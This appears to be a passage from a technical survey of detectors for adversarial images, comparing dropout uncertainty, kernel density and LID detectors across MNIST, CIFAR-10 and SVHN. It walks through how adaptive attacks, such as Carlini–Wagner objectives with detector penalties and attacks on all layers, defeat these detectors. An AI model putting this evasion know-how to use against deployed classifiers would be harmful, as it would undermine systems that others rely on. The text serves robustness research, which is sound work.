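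*Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* (Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik, 2025) later reported similar results from fitting curves to data with a gap in the middle. A Gaussian process and a Bayesian network became more uncertain inside the gap, while the dropout network's variance stayed about the same everywhere. Combining dropout networks trained from different starting points brought the results closer to those of the other two methods. A score that doesn't rise away from the training data is a poor measure of distance from the data manifold. However, these were small regression problems, and Djupskås and colleagues say that rejecting the method altogether would take further experiments.

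*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) compared uncertainty methods on retinal photographs, estimating how much each disease grade contributed to the uncertainty. By the paper's criterion, only 22.4% of the dropout estimates for one grade were reliable, while more than 60% of a Bayesian network's estimates were reliable for every grade. The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) lists underestimated uncertainty and sensitivity to the dropout rate among dropout's limitations, but notes that it remains a widely used baseline because it takes little computation.

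### Do better Bayesian networks detect adversarial examples?

If dropout fails because it is a crude approximation, a better approximation might succeed. Early results were encouraging. *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning* (2017) reported that several kinds of Bayesian network were uncertain about adversarial images, and concluded that such networks could be considered for detection. Smith and Gal tested MC dropout on photographs of cats and dogs, and mutual information detected BIM attacks with a ROC-AUC of about 0.73.

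Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) dispute both results in *Attacking Bayes*. They point out that the 2017 paper analysed only weak FGSM attacks on MNIST. They found several errors in Smith and Gal's code, including badly cropped noisy images and a softmax function applied twice, which distorts the gradients the attack follows. After they corrected the errors, detection was no better than chance.

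Feng and colleagues then ran their own tests on an equal mix of clean and adversarial images. They rejected the most uncertain images first and averaged the accuracy on the rest over rejection rates from 0 to 99%. If the classifier gets every clean image right and every adversarial one wrong, a perfect detector scores 87.5%, a random one 50%, and one that rejects all the clean images first 12.5%. One of the attacks was projected gradient descent (PGD), an iterative method similar to BIM, which here targeted only the classifier. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is a slow sampling method regarded as the gold standard for Bayesian networks.

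| Network and attack | MNIST | FashionMNIST (clothing) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, FGSM | 83.3% | 75.3% | 77.0% |
| Dropout, PGD | 24.6% | 31.9% | 22.9% |
| HMC, FGSM | 86.7% | 76.2% | – |
| HMC, PGD | 63.2% | 47.7% | – |

The FGSM results look slightly better than they are because the networks still classified some of those images correctly. On CIFAR-10, random rejection would have scored about 60% with the dropout network. Uncertainty still helped against this single-step attack. Against PGD, the dropout networks did much worse than random rejection, so they were generally more confident about adversarial images than clean ones. This matches what Feinman and colleagues saw with long-running BIM, although Feng and colleagues used entropy, not variance, as their score. Feng and colleagues found no advantage in using epistemic uncertainty alone.

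HMC did better than dropout, and on MNIST it kept some ability to detect PGD attacks. A more accurate posterior seems to help, but not enough to make a reliable detector. Feng and colleagues could run HMC only on a network with about 100,000 weights, so their results don't show how well it would work on larger ones. They also did not test LiBRe, which adds a Bayesian module designed for detection.

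*On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) also compared how well several uncertainty scores detect PGD attacks. Epistemic measures, the kind that dropout variance approximates, did worse than measures of total or aleatoric uncertainty. The paper also tried treating unusually low uncertainty as a sign of attack, which makes sense if attacks leave the network overconfident. An attacker who knows about this check could keep the uncertainty close to its original value.

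Some reports are still positive. *Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation* (2025) found that false points in laser scanner data clearly raised dropout uncertainty. But those points were spread evenly across the scene, so they resemble random noise more than a change optimised to fool a network. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) instead trains Bayesian networks on attacked inputs, so that robustness doesn't depend on the uncertainty estimate alone.

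## The combined detector and its results in 2017

Density misses adversarial images that land among the wrong class's training data, and dropout uncertainty misses those the network classifies confidently. Feinman and colleagues therefore fed both scores to a small classifier that estimates how likely an input is to be adversarial. Its overall ROC-AUC ranged from 85.54% to 92.59% across three image collections. All the attacks in these tests were oblivious, meaning they did not take the detector into account. Carlini and Wagner attacked the detector itself later the same year.

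### Combining the two scores

The two scores have very different scales. With ten classes, uncertainty lies between 0 and 0.9, while the logarithm of the density can be −20 or far lower. The detector therefore standardises each score by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A logistic regression then turns the standardised uncertainty u and log density d into a probability that the input is adversarial:

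p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b·u + c·d)))

Training sets the three numbers a, b and c so that adversarial images get probabilities near 1 and benign images get probabilities near 0.

For example, suppose uncertainty has a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.04, and log density has a mean of −10 and a standard deviation of 5. Suppose also that training gives a = −1, b = 1 and c = −1. The standardised values are in brackets.

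| Input | Uncertainty | Log density | Probability of being adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average on both scores | 0.02 (0) | −10 (0) | 0.27 |
| Suspicious on both | 0.10 (2) | −20 (−2) | 0.95 |
| Low density, no uncertainty | 0 (−0.5) | −20 (−2) | 0.62 |

The last input shows why the combination can help. The network is completely consistent about it, but the low density still makes it suspicious.

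A logistic regression can use each score in only one direction. If b, the weight on uncertainty, is positive, higher uncertainty always makes an input more suspicious. The detector then can't also treat unusually low uncertainty as a warning sign, even though some attacks produce it.

To train the regression, Feinman and colleagues attacked every training image that the network classified correctly. Their paper mentions only original and adversarial images as training data. Ma and colleagues, who followed the same method, also trained on images with random noise. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* likewise describes the detector as trained partly on noisy images.

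### Why noisy images count as benign

Feinman and colleagues added one noisy image to the benign class for each adversarial image. Without the noisy images, a detector could do well by flagging any alteration, even harmless camera grain. Neural networks usually classify images with random noise correctly, so rejecting those images would mostly throw away correct answers.

"Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts" matched its random noise to each attack. For FGSM and BIM, it added Gaussian noise to every pixel, with the same average L2 length as the adversarial changes. JSMA and the Carlini–Wagner attack push a limited number of pixels to their minimum or maximum value, so for these it counted the altered pixels and flipped the same number of randomly chosen pixels to one of those values.

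This made some attacks harder to detect. On MNIST, 92.2% of FGSM images had higher uncertainty than their originals, but only 79.5% had higher uncertainty than their noisy counterparts.

Some of the noise was harmful, though. The networks classified only 79.2% of noisy images correctly on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The test counts a rejected noisy image as a false alarm even when rejecting it prevents a mistake.

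### The networks and the attacks

For MNIST, Feinman and colleagues used LeNet, a small convolutional network from 1989, which classified 98.7% of normal test images correctly. They added a layer to it for SVHN and reached 92.2%. For CIFAR-10, they trained a 12-layer convolutional network that reached 82.6%. All three networks dropped half the units in their final layers during training.

They ran the four attacks in five settings, because they used two versions of BIM, one that stops as soon as the label flips (BIM-A) and one that continues well past that point (BIM-B). They used the L0 version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, which changes few pixels. They attacked only test images that the network had classified correctly, because an attacker has no reason to alter an image the network already gets wrong. After each attack, the networks classified at most about 7% of the images correctly.

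The attacks distorted images by very different amounts. On CIFAR-10, BIM-A had an average L2 distortion of 0.48, equivalent to changing every colour value by about two brightness levels out of 255. On SVHN, FGSM averaged 7.08, or about 33 levels.

It makes sense to attack only correctly classified images, but also removing the misclassified ones from the benign class can make a detector look better. Ma and colleagues removed them, which excluded about 15% of the CIFAR-10 test images. In normal use, the detector would receive those images too, and many probably have high uncertainty or low density, so the false positive rate would be higher than in the test.

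### The 2017 results

Feinman and colleagues reported these ROC-AUCs for the combined detector:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 90.57% | 72.23% | 89.04% |
| BIM-A | 97.23% | 81.05% | 82.12% |
| BIM-B | 82.06% | 95.41% | 99.91% |
| JSMA | 98.13% | 91.52% | 91.34% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 97.94% | 92.17% | 92.82% |
| All attacks together | 92.59% | 85.54% | 90.20% |

The overall figures combine very different results for different attacks. The lowest score was 72.23%, for FGSM on CIFAR-10, although FGSM is the simplest of the attacks. This score means that in more than a quarter of random pairs of one benign and one adversarial image, the detector rated the benign image as more suspicious. The detector was nearly perfect against BIM-B on SVHN, scoring 99.91%.

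Larger distortion may explain some of that near-perfect score. On SVHN, BIM-B changed images about eight times as much as BIM-A (an L2 distance of 6.56 compared with 0.83). Distortion can't be the whole explanation, though, because on MNIST, BIM-B also changed images more than BIM-A but was harder to detect.

### Where the two signals complement each other

Feinman and colleagues also compared each adversarial image with its own original. This table gives the share of adversarial images whose scores were more suspicious than those of their originals.

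| Attack | MNIST: higher uncertainty | MNIST: lower density | CIFAR-10: higher uncertainty | CIFAR-10: lower density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 92.2% | 95.6% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| BIM-A | 99.2% | 98.0% | 83.4% | 76.4% |
| BIM-B | 60.7% | 90.5% | 4.0% | 98.8% |
| JSMA | 98.7% | 98.5% | 93.5% | 91.5% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 98.5% | 98.4% | 92.9% | 92.4% |

BIM-B gives the clearest case for using both signals. On CIFAR-10, it rarely raised uncertainty but lowered density for 98.8% of images. For each of the other attacks, the percentage of images with raised uncertainty was within about seven points of the percentage with lowered density.

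These percentages don't show whether the signals flag the same images. For FGSM on CIFAR-10, the share of images with at least one suspicious change could be anywhere from 74.7% to 100%. A detector in use also has no access to the original image, so it has to compare an image's scores with those of other images, which is harder.

The paper's ROC curves show the combined detector doing better than either signal alone. Ma and colleagues measured the size of this gain with networks they had trained themselves. They trained and tested a separate detector for each attack and obtained these ROC-AUCs on CIFAR-10:

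| Detector | FGSM | BIM-A | BIM-B | JSMA | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 64.92% | 68.38% | 98.70% | 85.77% | 91.35% |
| Uncertainty | 70.53% | 81.60% | 97.32% | 87.36% | 91.39% |
| Both | 70.40% | 81.33% | 98.90% | 88.91% | 93.77% |

The combined detector improved on the better of its two signals by at most 2.4 percentage points, but did slightly worse than that signal on FGSM and BIM-A. Across all three datasets, the gain exceeded two points in only 3 of 15 cases.

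An operator doesn't know in advance which signal will work better. On MNIST, uncertainty scored higher against JSMA (88.74% versus 68.77% for density), while density scored higher against the Carlini–Wagner attack (95.15% versus 71.30% for uncertainty). The combined detector scored above 90% against both attacks. Its main benefit is avoiding each signal's worst failures.

### Is the detector oblivious to the attack?

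In their abstract, Feinman and colleagues describe their method as "oblivious to the attack algorithm". That is true of the two scores, because computing an image's density or dropout uncertainty doesn't require knowing how the image was altered.

The combined detector's logistic regression was trained on adversarial images from the same four attacks used to test it. The 2017 paper also describes building classifiers "for each dataset and attack", which may mean that each attack had its own regression. If so, each score for a single attack assumes that the operator knows which attack is coming.

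Their paper criticises an earlier detector, a small network attached to the classifier, because it needs generated adversarial images for training and so learns from only some of the possible attacks. The same criticism applies less strongly to the combined detector because its regression learns only three numbers.

The regression's few fitted numbers can depend heavily on the attack used in training. In the table above, uncertainty alone scored 97.32% against BIM-B on CIFAR-10. BIM-B makes uncertainty unusually low, and Ma and colleagues had trained the regression on BIM-B images, so low uncertainty counted as evidence of an attack. When they trained it on FGSM images, which tend to have high uncertainty, the score against BIM-B fell to 2.65%. The two scores add up to almost exactly 100%, so the second regression ranked the images in nearly the reverse order of the first.

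The density detector's performance depended less on the training attack. Its regression, trained only on FGSM images, scored 89.71% against BIM-B and 91.22% against the Carlini–Wagner attack. Adversarial images had lower density than benign ones under every attack, so the relationship the regression learned from FGSM images also held for the others. Ma and colleagues did not run this test on the combined detector.

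### What "across architectures" means

Feinman and colleagues also wrote that their method generalises well across architectures. They tested three convolutional networks, two of them versions of LeNet. For each one, they recorded new reference features, chose a new bandwidth and trained a new logistic regression. The results show that the procedure works on more than one network, but not that a detector fitted to one network works on another, which is what an operator needs after replacing a model. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *GraphRectify*, describe detectors as often tied to the classifier they were trained on.

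Ma and colleagues' experiments support the narrower claim. Their CIFAR-10 network also had 12 layers, and with a newly fitted detector, the combined scores were within four percentage points of the 2017 scores on every attack. The MNIST results were less consistent. Against BIM-B, the combined detector scored 82.06% in Feinman and colleagues' experiments and 98.81% in Ma and colleagues' experiments, which used a different network and a larger bandwidth. Even when refitted, the detector can perform quite differently on two networks that both classify digits almost perfectly.

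### Local intrinsic dimensionality

Ma and colleagues were comparing the 2017 detector with their own, which uses local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), the rate at which the number of neighbours grows with distance. They estimate it from an input's k nearest neighbours as

LID(x) = −1 / ( (1/k) · Σ log(rᵢ / rₖ) )

where rᵢ is the distance to the i-th nearest neighbour and rₖ is the distance to the farthest of the k. If three neighbours lie at distances 0.5, 0.8 and 1, the estimate is about 3.3. If they lie at 0.9, 0.95 and 1, it is about 19. In a high-dimensional region, most of the neighbours lie near the outer edge of the neighbourhood, so the distances are nearly equal and the estimate is high.

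Their detector computes this estimate in every layer of the network and feeds all the values to a logistic regression. It had a higher ROC-AUC than the combined 2017 detector in all 15 comparisons:

| Attack | MNIST: 2017 detector | MNIST: LID | CIFAR-10: 2017 detector | CIFAR-10: LID | SVHN: 2017 detector | SVHN: LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 82.43% | 96.89% | 70.40% | 82.38% | 86.86% | 97.61% |
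| BIM-A | 99.20% | 99.60% | 81.33% | 82.51% | 83.63% | 87.55% |
| BIM-B | 98.81% | 99.83% | 98.90% | 99.78% | 99.52% | 99.72% |
| JSMA | 90.12% | 92.24% | 88.91% | 95.87% | 93.19% | 95.07% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 95.35% | 99.24% | 93.77% | 98.94% | 90.66% | 97.60% |

The LID detector's margin over the 2017 detector was largest for FGSM, at 11 to 14 percentage points, and often small for BIM. Some of the advantage may come from using more layers. The CIFAR-10 version of the LID detector used 26 values, while the 2017 detector used two. Ma and colleagues didn't test kernel density across all the layers, so their results don't show how much of the advantage comes from the extra layers and how much from LID itself.

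### Later tests under oblivious attacks

*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* tested eight detectors against attackers who did not know about them. On MNIST, the 2017 detector caught 52.97% of adversarial images on average, the lowest rate of the eight, with a false positive rate of 2.32%. LID caught 76.10%, with 1.23% false positives. Feature squeezing, which compares the network's predictions for an image and for simplified copies of it, caught 94.61%, with 5.27% false positives.

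Some of the 2017 detector's failures were nearly total. Against one setting of PGD, it caught 0.04% of adversarial images and raised no false alarms. The logistic regression was evidently labelling almost everything benign, even though it had been trained on data from the same attack. These rates are for a single threshold. A lower one might have caught more, but an operator who used the regression's own decisions would have had almost no protection.

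A stricter test came from Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022), in *MEAD*. They trained each detector that needs adversarial examples on one setting of PGD and tested it on many other attacks. They grouped the attacks by type and size of distortion, and counted an image as detected only if the detector caught every successful attack on it in the group. The 2017 detector had the lowest average ROC-AUC of five detectors:

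| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 detector | 51.5% | 53.0% |
| LID | 85.4% | 64.0% |
| Feature squeezing | 72.8% | 66.4% |
| MagNet (reconstructs images with autoencoders) | 93.4% | 64.6% |
| NSS (uses pixel statistics of natural images) | 90.7% | 71.8% |

To catch 95% of attacks on CIFAR-10, the 2017 detector would have to reject 95.2% of natural images. This is partly because of the strict way of counting. When Granese and colleagues considered each attack objective separately, most of the detector's average scores on CIFAR-10 were between 65% and 74%. Their CIFAR-10 classifier was a ResNet-18, which normally has no dropout layers. Unless they added some, the uncertainty score was always zero and the detector relied on density alone.

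### Its place in recent research

Researchers now cite the 2017 detector more often than they test it. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) discusses it as related work but reports no score. *AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) cites it among early methods based on a network's confidence. The *AEGIS* comparison of detectors includes LID and MC dropout but not the combination of density and dropout.

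LID and the Mahalanobis detector have become more common baselines. The Mahalanobis detector also measures distance in the network's hidden layers, but it fits a Gaussian to each class, so it doesn't need to compare an input with every training image. *Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) and *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) compare their methods with both. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) includes the Mahalanobis detector and feature squeezing among its baselines.

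Newer detectors have in turn outperformed LID. In tests by Yun and colleagues on a 110-layer CIFAR-10 network, LID had a ROC-AUC of 73.61% against FGSM and 67.98% against PGD, even when its training data included the attacks used in the test. BEYOND, a 2024 detector that uses a separate pretrained network to compare an image with altered copies of itself, scored 98.89% and 99.28% without training on any adversarial examples.

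## Attacks designed to pass the detector

An attacker who knows about the 2017 detectors can get past both of them. Carlini and Wagner showed this for each detector separately, in a study that defeated ten detectors from seven papers. On CIFAR-10, the density detector failed even against an attack that did not take it into account. The dropout-uncertainty detector did better than any other in the study. Evading it on CIFAR-10 took about five times as much distortion, but the altered images still looked the same as the originals to a person.

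All the attacks used the L2 version of the Carlini–Wagner attack and tried to make the network assign each image to a chosen wrong class. The MNIST network classified 99.4% of normal images correctly, and the CIFAR-10 network classified 91.5% correctly. The CIFAR-10 network was a ResNet, a deep network with shortcut connections that let activations skip layers.

| | Density, MNIST | Density, CIFAR-10 | Dropout, MNIST | Dropout, CIFAR-10 |
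|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oblivious attack | Detector works | Detector fails | 75% caught | 95% caught |
| Distortion with no detector | 2.05 | – | 2.05 | about 0.2 |
| Distortion of the adaptive attack | 3.81 | Not needed | 3.68 | 1.1 |
| Attack without the detector's parameters | Succeeds at equal distortion | Not needed | 90% succeed, or 98% at distortion 4.23 | – |

An L2 distortion of 2.05 on MNIST is equivalent to changing every pixel by about 19 brightness levels out of 255, and 3.81 to about 35. On CIFAR-10, a distortion of 1.1 is equivalent to about 5 levels.

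### What the attacker optimises

The ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack minimises the distortion plus a penalty that stays positive until the classifier gives the wrong label. An adaptive attack adds a second penalty, which stays positive until the detector accepts the image:

distortion + c · (penalty for not fooling the classifier + penalty for being detected)

Gradient descent then searches for a nearby image that lowers both penalties. This is possible because both detectors compute their scores from the network's activations with smooth formulas, so the attacker can calculate how each pixel affects a score the same way as for the classifier's output. The attacker has hundreds or thousands of pixel values to adjust and only two conditions to meet.

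The hard part is choosing a penalty that gradient descent can follow. If the penalty varies by several orders of magnitude during the search, no single constant c can balance it against the distortion. Carlini and Wagner found that using the most obvious penalty often made a detector look much stronger than it was.

### Evading the density detector

On MNIST, the density detector catches Carlini–Wagner images made without accounting for the detector, so the attacker must raise their density. Carlini and Wagner used a penalty based on the negative logarithm of the density. The penalty drops to zero once an image's density reaches the median for the training images, which makes the image at least as typical, by this measure, as half the training set.

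In the earlier example with two features, the three training images have densities of 0.74, 0.66 and 0.66, so the median is 0.66. The adversarial input at (2, 2) has a density of 0.034. If the attacker changes the pixels to move its features to (3.7, 0.5), its density rises to 0.69 and the penalty disappears. The detector measures only the features, so the attacker doesn't need to make the picture look like the wrong class.

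The kernel-density detector made the attack harder on MNIST. The attack still succeeded, but its average distortion rose from 2.05 on an unprotected network to 3.81, a level at which people can begin to notice the changes.

The attacker doesn't need the stored reference features either. In another test, the defender computed densities from 95% of the training data and the attacker from the other 5%. The attack worked just as well, with the same distortion, because two samples of the same kind of image give similar densities. This test doesn't show what happens when the network differs, since the attacker still had full access to the classifier.

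### Why the CIFAR-10 results disagree

On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner compared each original image with its closest adversarial version and found that the adversarial version had higher density 80% of the time. A detector that flags low density would therefore tend to reject the originals first. Yet Feinman and colleagues had reported that the Carlini–Wagner attack lowered density for 92.4% of CIFAR-10 images. Both papers compared each adversarial image with its own original, so the type of comparison doesn't explain the difference.

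The attacks differed, however. Feinman and colleagues used the L0 version, and their adversarial images had an average L2 distortion of 2.70, more than ten times the distortion in the later study. The smaller changes in the later study may have been harder to detect.

But the version of the attack can't be the whole explanation, because Ma and colleagues also used the L2 version, and density alone still detected it with a ROC-AUC of 91.35%. They used a 12-layer convolutional network with an accuracy of 84.56%, much like the one in the original paper.

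Tests on deeper networks suggest that the network matters more. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) tested a detector that combined density with the network's confidence in its prediction rather than with dropout uncertainty. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, its ROC-AUC was 58.72% on a 100-layer DenseNet and 55.93% on a 34-layer ResNet, both close to chance.

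The bandwidth may also have contributed. Carlini and Wagner don't state which one they used, and a bandwidth that suits one network can be wrong for another. None of these experiments changed only the network, so the network is the most likely cause but not a proven one. Good results on a small convolutional network don't guarantee that the density detector will work on a ResNet.

### Evading dropout uncertainty

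Dropout uncertainty caught 75% of oblivious Carlini–Wagner images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. This is consistent with the attack's tendency to stop close to the decision boundary, where the thinned networks are most likely to disagree. Carlini and Wagner used 30 passes per image and found that the number made little difference above 20.

The first adaptive attack treated "detected" as an extra class and searched for an image that the combined system would assign to a chosen wrong class. The detector still caught 60% of the resulting images. Gradient descent performed poorly because the uncertainty score, which is computed from softmax probabilities, can vary by orders of magnitude. In the earlier two-class example, it fell from 0.11 at the boundary to 0.0000003 far from it.

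In the second attack, Carlini and Wagner made several thinned networks by fixing random choices of dropped units, then searched for one image that all of these networks assigned to the same wrong class. If enough thinned networks agree, networks made from other random choices will probably agree too, and the uncertainty will be low. The objective used logits instead of the uncertainty score, so gradient descent could follow it.

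The new attack succeeded 98% of the time, with an average distortion of 3.68 on MNIST and 1.1 on CIFAR-10. The detector was the same in both attempts. Anyone who had stopped after the first attempt would have reported that the detector resisted an adaptive attack more than half the time.

### Why dropout was "not completely broken"

Carlini and Wagner called dropout uncertainty the only defence in their study that was "not completely broken" because, they said, it made an attack with full knowledge nearly as hard as one without the network's parameters.

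Fooling many thinned networks at once is much like fooling a network the attacker can't inspect, because in both cases the image has to exploit something the networks have in common. On CIFAR-10, an adversarial image that transfers to another network needs about four times the distortion of one made for one known network, which is close to the fivefold increase that dropout caused.

To test transfer, Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks on different subsets of the training data and attacked one of them. The images fooled the other network and its dropout detector 90% of the time. Raising the distortion by 15%, to 4.23, increased the success rate to 98%. They regarded this small increase in distortion as a success for the defence, because it meant that an attacker with full knowledge already needed most of the distortion required by an attacker without it.

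The detector may add little protection, though, against an attacker who never had the parameters. In a separate test in the same paper, attacks transferred between undefended MNIST networks 98% of the time at an average distortion of 5.1. The set-ups may not match exactly, but the dropout detector clearly didn't force attackers to use more distortion than that.

Carlini and Wagner also describe 3.68 as the largest distortion that any of the ten defences required, but their own figure for the kernel-density detector on MNIST is slightly larger, at 3.81. The dropout detector's advantage was on CIFAR-10, where another detector, a small network attached to the classifier's inner layers, raised the distortion by only 34%.

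Carlini and Wagner considered randomisation the most promising direction for further work, especially if someone could stop adversarial examples from transferring between networks.

### Does combining the scores help?

Carlini and Wagner attacked each signal separately, not the logistic regression that Feinman and colleagues used to combine them. An attacker facing the combined detector must keep both density normal and uncertainty low, and these goals can conflict. On CIFAR-10, running BIM well past the boundary made uncertainty unusually low but also lowered density for 98.8% of images.

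An attack can include a penalty for each score, so any conflict between the two scores may raise the distortion without preventing evasion. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) used adaptive attacks to defeat three combined defences with low distortion. Two had parts designed to work together, and the third joined three independent defences. The 2017 detector also combines weak signals, so using two scores probably doesn't make it secure either.

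### How to test a detector

Based on these failures, Carlini and Wagner recommend that anyone proposing a detector start by testing it against a strong iterative attack, because results against weak attacks are misleading. For example, the detector attached to the classifier's inner layers caught 99% of FGSM and JSMA images, but against the Carlini–Wagner attack, the best version they could train caught 81%, with a false positive rate of 28%.

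Researchers should show that an attacker who knows the detector can't evade it. They should report true and false positive rates together, ideally including the true positive rate at 1% false positives, because accuracy alone doesn't show how often a detector rejects normal images. A detector with 60% accuracy could be useful if it never rejects a normal image, but worthless if it rejects many.

Evaluations should also use harder data than MNIST. One of the ten detectors used principal component analysis, which describes images by their main directions of variation, and found a clear difference between natural and adversarial digits, but the difference disappeared on CIFAR-10. It came from the border of MNIST images, which is almost always black in the originals but which attacks tend to brighten slightly.

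The last recommendation is to release the code, which had been done for only three of the ten detectors. Feinman and colleagues had released their code, used a strong attack, tested three datasets and published ROC curves. Their evaluation mainly lacked an adaptive attack, and their detector later failed against one.

Adaptive tests have since become a normal part of such papers. For example, Vashagh and Razavi-Far include attacks on both the classifier and the detector when they test detectors moved between networks. But these tests are reliable only if the attack is strong.

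### Detectors that use several layers

Ma and colleagues' evaluation of their LID detector, which uses every layer of the network, shows how an adaptive test can mislead. They ran a Carlini–Wagner attack with an added penalty on LID in the layer before the softmax. The full detector caught every attack on all three datasets, and a version restricted to that layer caught at least 95.7%. They concluded that adding LID to the attacker's objective did not make detection harder.

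*On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) weakened the same kind of detector without targeting it, using ordinary Carlini–Wagner attacks set to produce more confident mistakes. On CIFAR-10, the detector's ROC-AUC fell from 99.05% at the lowest attack confidence to 82.87% at the highest, and the share of attacks it caught fell from 89.17% to 40.38%, even though the detector had been trained on the same attack at the same confidence. Images that evade LID are evidently common, so the earlier adaptive attack probably failed because its search was poor.

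A detector that uses more layers gives the attacker more to match. In *Generating Distributional Adversarial Examples to Evade Statistical Detectors* (Kaya, Zafar and colleagues, 2022), an attack that made the features look natural in only one layer left clear traces in others. After an attack on the fifth layer of a ResNet-50, a statistical test recognised only 3% of adversarial sets at that layer but all of them at the fourteenth.

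Kaya and colleagues therefore attacked all the layers together. Their objective combines the usual penalty for failing to fool the classifier with a measure of how far a set of adversarial images differs from a set of natural ones in each layer. They compared sets rather than matching each image to a single natural one, because two images that are close in one layer are often far apart in another. With this objective, 97% of the CIFAR-10 images fooled the network, and the tests detected at most 3% of sets of 100 images in any layer.

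The attack also defeated detectors that judge one image at a time, including the 2017 density detector, although Kaya and colleagues had not adapted the attack to any of them. The table shows the percentage of natural images each detector would have to reject to catch 95% of adversarial ones. Random guessing would reject 95% of natural images.

| Detector | Ordinary PGD | Attack on all layers |
|---|---|---|
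| Density | 40% | 95% |
| I-Defender (models each class's features as a mixture of Gaussians) | 34% | 92% |
| The odds are odd (measures how logits respond to noise) | 56% | 88% |
| JTLA (combines neighbour statistics from all layers) | 83% | 90% |

In the first column, the density detector can work to some extent on a deep ResNet, but only against certain attacks, and rejecting 40% of natural images would still make it impractical. In the second column, it performs no better than chance.

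The attack was much weaker without access to the exact network. When Kaya and colleagues made the images on one ResNet-50 and used them against another, the success rate fell to 46%. Tests on the second network's most revealing layer detected 84% of sets of 100 of these images, and 100% of sets of ordinary PGD images with a similar success rate. These tests judged whole sets, so the density detector, which judges single images, might not benefit as much from the change of network.

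### Feature distance and adaptive training in 2026

Recent tests of detectors based on feature distance show the same pattern. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) studied the Mahalanobis detector on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The detector caught 98% of ordinary PGD images with a false positive rate of 5%.

Most of the paper concerns a different kind of image, changed so much that people can no longer recognise the object, although the network still gives the original, correct label. The Mahalanobis detector caught all of these images when the attack was oblivious. When Borji added the feature distance to the attacker's objective, detection fell to 0%, while at least 99% of the images kept their label and the distortion hardly changed. A second detector fitted to separate data did no better, so the attacker didn't need to know the detector's parameters.

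This is weaker evidence about ordinary adversarial examples, because an attacker who keeps the correct label can leave the features near their original class, while an ordinary attack has to move them close to those of another class. But the experiment confirms that an image can look nothing like the training data and still have features that pass as normal.

Training a detector on adaptive attacks seems to help. *Learning to Verify* (2026) compares a detector trained this way with others that use confidence or features, and attacks each one through its own score. The others missed far more adversarial images. Even so, in one test with a 5% false positive rate, 53.80% of PGD attacks got past the new detector. Without the adaptive training, 99.80% did, and the ROC-AUC was 0.98% instead of 81.66%. An ROC-AUC that close to zero means the detector rated adversarial images as more normal than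 almost all the natural ones.

### Is detection really easier than classification?

Researchers turned to detection partly because it looked easier than classifying adversarial examples correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector robust to changes of size ε can be turned into a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2, although that classifier may take an impractical amount of computation.

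Here the detector includes the classifier it protects, so it either labels or rejects each image. It is robust on a natural image if it labels that image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels each altered version within distance ε.

The new classifier first runs the detector on the input and uses the detector's label if it gives one. If the detector rejects the input, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label.

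For example, suppose ε is 2 and an attacker has moved an image by at most 1. The search covers everything within 1 of the altered image. The original is in that region and the detector accepts it, so the search must find an image the detector accepts. It might find a different image, but that image can be at most 1 + 1 = 2 from the original. The detector is robust up to distance 2, so any image it accepts there has the correct label.

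Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Conversely, a classifier that is robust to ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust to ε by rejecting any input that has a differently labelled image within ε/2.

The most robust CIFAR-10 model mentioned earlier classifies 75.28% of images correctly under a standard set of attacks that can change each pixel value by up to 8/255. If that figure held against every possible attack of that size, the reverse result would imply that a detector exists that is robust on at least 75.28% of images for changes of up to 16/255. But that detector might reject or mislabel nearly a quarter of unaltered images, and running it exactly would be impractical.

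### What the 2017 results would imply

Tramèr used the theorem to check the published results of 14 detectors. For 12 of them, the results implied a classifier far more robust than any known at the time, which none of the papers had claimed. The likely explanation was that most of the papers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, and a detector that catches those may still fail against others.

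The 2017 detector was among those whose results looked too good. Tramèr subtracted its false-positive rate, its rate of missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100%, which gave a robust accuracy of at least 43% on CIFAR-10 at an L2 distance of 2.7. The theorem implies that such a detector could be turned into a classifier with 43% accuracy under attacks of up to 1.35, higher than the 36% achieved by the best known classifier.

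That gap is small compared with others in the survey. For the LID detector on MNIST, the published results implied at least 99%, while the best classifier reached 72%. The calculation also assumes that the attacks in each paper were the worst possible, and it treats 2.7 as a limit on the attacker, although that figure was close to an average distortion in the 2017 tests. It shows that the 2017 results deserved suspicion, which Carlini and Wagner's attacks had already confirmed.

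The theorem still allows a practical detector to exist without leading to a practical classifier. The classifier it constructs from a detector has to search every image within a certain distance, which is intractable for a neural network. Tramèr argues that this leaves little room for such a detector, because the evidence suggests that a lack of training data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computation, and the construction needs no extra data.

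Results for certified defences, whose robustness is mathematically proven, fit the predicted factor of two. One certified classifier was robust on 39% of CIFAR-10 images for changes of up to 4/255, and one certified detector was robust on 37% for changes of up to 8/255.

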